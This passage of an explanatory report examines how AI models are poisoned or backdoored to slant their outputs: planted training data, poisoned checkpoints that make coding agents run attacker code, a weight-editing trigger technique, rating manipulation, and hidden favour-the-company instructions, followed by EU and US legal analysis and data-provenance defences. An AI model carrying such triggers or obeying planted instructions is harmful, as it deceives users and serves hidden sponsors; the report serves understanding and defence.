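Some evidence supports the training route too. DFRLab found the network's articles in the web archive Common Crawl, along with further signs that language models had absorbed them. But a page's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee that it will influence a model. Graf and colleagues found that filters remove most pages with planted comments and that instruction tuning weakens the effect of those that remain. The network's sites, however, consist entirely of propaganda written as news, which might pass the filters more easily than a comment section does.

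### Chinese models and state narratives

The US government has tested Chinese models for political slant through a centre at NIST. In an evaluation published in autumn 2025, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the evaluation compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, using questions about politically sensitive subjects. The ratio doesn't show how common such answers were, and a test for Chinese narratives can't reveal whether the American models have slants of their own.

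In a later test, the same NIST centre found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as heavily censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's most censored model, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Switching languages therefore changes the model's behaviour much as a backdoor trigger would.

The slant in the model's Chinese answers could have a more ordinary explanation than a hidden trigger. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer has an open legal reason to train the model to answer differently in Chinese. The Chinese-language web is also censored, and a model that learned from it would pick up some of the same gaps. The answers are slanted for the reader in either case, but the tests measured only outputs and did not examine how Moonshot AI had trained the model, so they can't show that anyone planted a hidden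 trigger.

### How a poisoned dataset or model reaches a product

A company that builds on someone else's checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can pick up a backdoor from the checkpoint or from the outside data it uses for further training. Either way, the attacker doesn't need access to the finished product.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft on 12 November 2026, discusses how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to execute an attacker's code. The paper is about hijacking computers, not persuasion. A coding agent is an obvious target because it can do damage as soon as the trigger appears, while a slanted chatbot has to persuade its readers one at a time.

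Some attackers could alter a model's weights directly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a technique the researchers called Lazarus, which plants a trigger by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. A compromised employee account or storage system could give an attacker the necessary access, so a company's own models are exposed as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. As demonstrated, it forces the model to output one particular command, so it would be poorly suited to slanting a model's answers.

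Attackers could also influence a model more slowly, through user feedback. Many chatbots have a "thumbs up" button, and some developers train on the ratings. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that attackers could draw out subtly biased answers and repeatedly rate them highly until the model shifts toward that bias. They wouldn't need access to the company's systems, but they would presumably need a large number of accounts.

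### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has four conditions, and a regulator has to establish all of them:

- The AI system uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or ones that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
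- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a regulator obtained Y-Tech's contract to put X-Co's branding on burgers in generated pictures. The payment and the agreement to keep the details subtle would be good evidence for the first condition. The next two would be harder to prove, because no experiment has shown that a logo in a generated picture changes what people decide. The case would probably fail on the fourth, since eating at one burger chain instead of another is hardly a significant harm. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that Y-Tech meant to hurt anybody, but would have to show that harm was at least likely. The ban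 would apply much more clearly to a planted slant that steered patients away from a treatment they needed.

According to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. Whether Y-Tech has manipulated anyone may therefore depend partly on whether it has broken advertising rules.

Someone who republishes a backdoored model may escape the ban until somebody builds a product on its weights. The ban covers AI systems that a company sells, supplies or uses, and the Act treats weights alone as a component of a system. The person who builds the product may not know about the backdoor.

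The Act also explicitly covers poisoning. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to take appropriate measures against attacks on their training data and any pretrained components. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until at least December 2027. A general image generator or chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so these duties would not cover Y-Tech even after they start.

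Since August 2025, the EU has also required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and secure their models against attack. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among these risks. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original, which is far more than it takes to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning.

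Other transparency duties began to apply in August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are talking to an AI system and mark generated pictures and text as artificial. Neither duty would expose the deal between X-Co and Y-Tech, because a picture can carry a correct AI label without any sign that somebody paid for the burger wrapper to appear in it.

### Undisclosed advertising

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the burger deal better than the AI Act does. A business breaks it by concealing its commercial intent, if that is likely to lead the average consumer to a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. Nobody has to show significant harm or bad intent. The EU's highest court has also ruled that the relevant decisions include entering a shop. The regulator would still have to persuade a court that the logo was likely to change such a decision.

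EU law always treats some practices as unfair, including paying for promotion in editorial content without making this clear and hiding that a company paid for its place in search results. It's unsettled whether a generated picture counts as editorial content, or whether a chatbot's list of restaurants counts as search results. If a political party paid for a planted cue, the EU's rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, could require a label that names the sponsor.

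The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices if it shows that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has applied this standard to advertisements that look like independent articles, and its staff advised in 2023 that people should know when a commercial relationship influences an AI product's response. The FTC would have a fairly clear case against a company whose chatbot recommends McDonald's because McDonald's paid for it.

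The branded burger is a less clear case. In 2005, FTC staff turned down a request to require labels on product placements in television programmes. They reasoned that showing a product on screen usually involves no factual claim about it, so viewers who don't know about the payment aren't misled about the product's qualities. The same could be true of a logo on a wrapper. But television viewers know they are watching somebody else's creation, while Y-Tech's users believe they are getting a picture of what they asked for.

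The purpose of the hidden instructions that Microsoft found in the summary buttons is easy to prove, because they are worded as requests to favour the company. But there is no evidence that the assistant followed them and that somebody then chose differently. With a backdoor in the weights, even the purpose would be hard to prove without a contract, emails or a witness. Logos in the pictures would not be enough, because a clean model produces them too.

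### A stranger's poisoned dataset

Suppose instead that an unknown person publishes a free collection of pictures, some of which show bald presidents in red ties, and a developer trains a generator on it. The person who published the pictures hasn't supplied or used an AI system, so the AI Act's ban doesn't obviously apply to them. The developer has supplied one, but didn't intend to manipulate anyone. The ban can also cover unintended manipulative effects, but a regulator would again have to find significant harm, which a red tie seems unlikely to cause.

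Consumer law applies to businesses and the people who act for them. It could cover a company that poisoned a dataset to spread its own logo, as in the scenario Jang and colleagues describe, if an investigator could trace the dataset to the company. It wouldn't cover someone with a political motive and no sponsor.

It is unclear whether publishing a misleading dataset counts as unauthorised damage under computer-crime laws. Both the EU and the United States make it an offence to damage data or systems intentionally and without permission, but the developer chose to download the pictures and train on them. Prosecutors would also have to prove what the stranger meant to do, which the evidence may not show, because the pictures are lawful and leaving a tie out of a caption does not prove intent.

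The developer's published summary of training data may not help investigators much, because it describes the main sources and could omit a collection of a few hundred pictures.

### Official guidance on the origin of data and models

Because the law does little to reach outsiders who plant backdoors, developers depend more on checking what they download. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and their counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published voluntary advice on securing AI training data. They recommend recording where data came from, using digital signatures and checking cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.

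Hashes work well against attackers who use expired domains to change the pictures in a web dataset. If the dataset's creator published a hash for each picture, the developer's software can discard every picture that no longer matches. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, says such attacks on large datasets are increasingly practical and calls for protecting the whole chain, from the collected data to the working model. *AI Integrity* proposes signing and verifying checkpoints at each stage of development, so that nobody can swap in poisoned weights unnoticed.

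Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its stated base model. Pogorelec explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while an edit like Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. This check seems less useful against hidden persuasion, because Yan and colleagues planted their slant through ordinary fine-tuning, which should leave broad changes like those of a legitimate update.

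Records of origin make a model's history more transparent but don't establish that it behaves safely, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes in general terms. If the stranger signs the poisoned collection and publishes the correct hashes, the developer's checks will confirm that the pictures are exactly the ones the stranger intended to supply.
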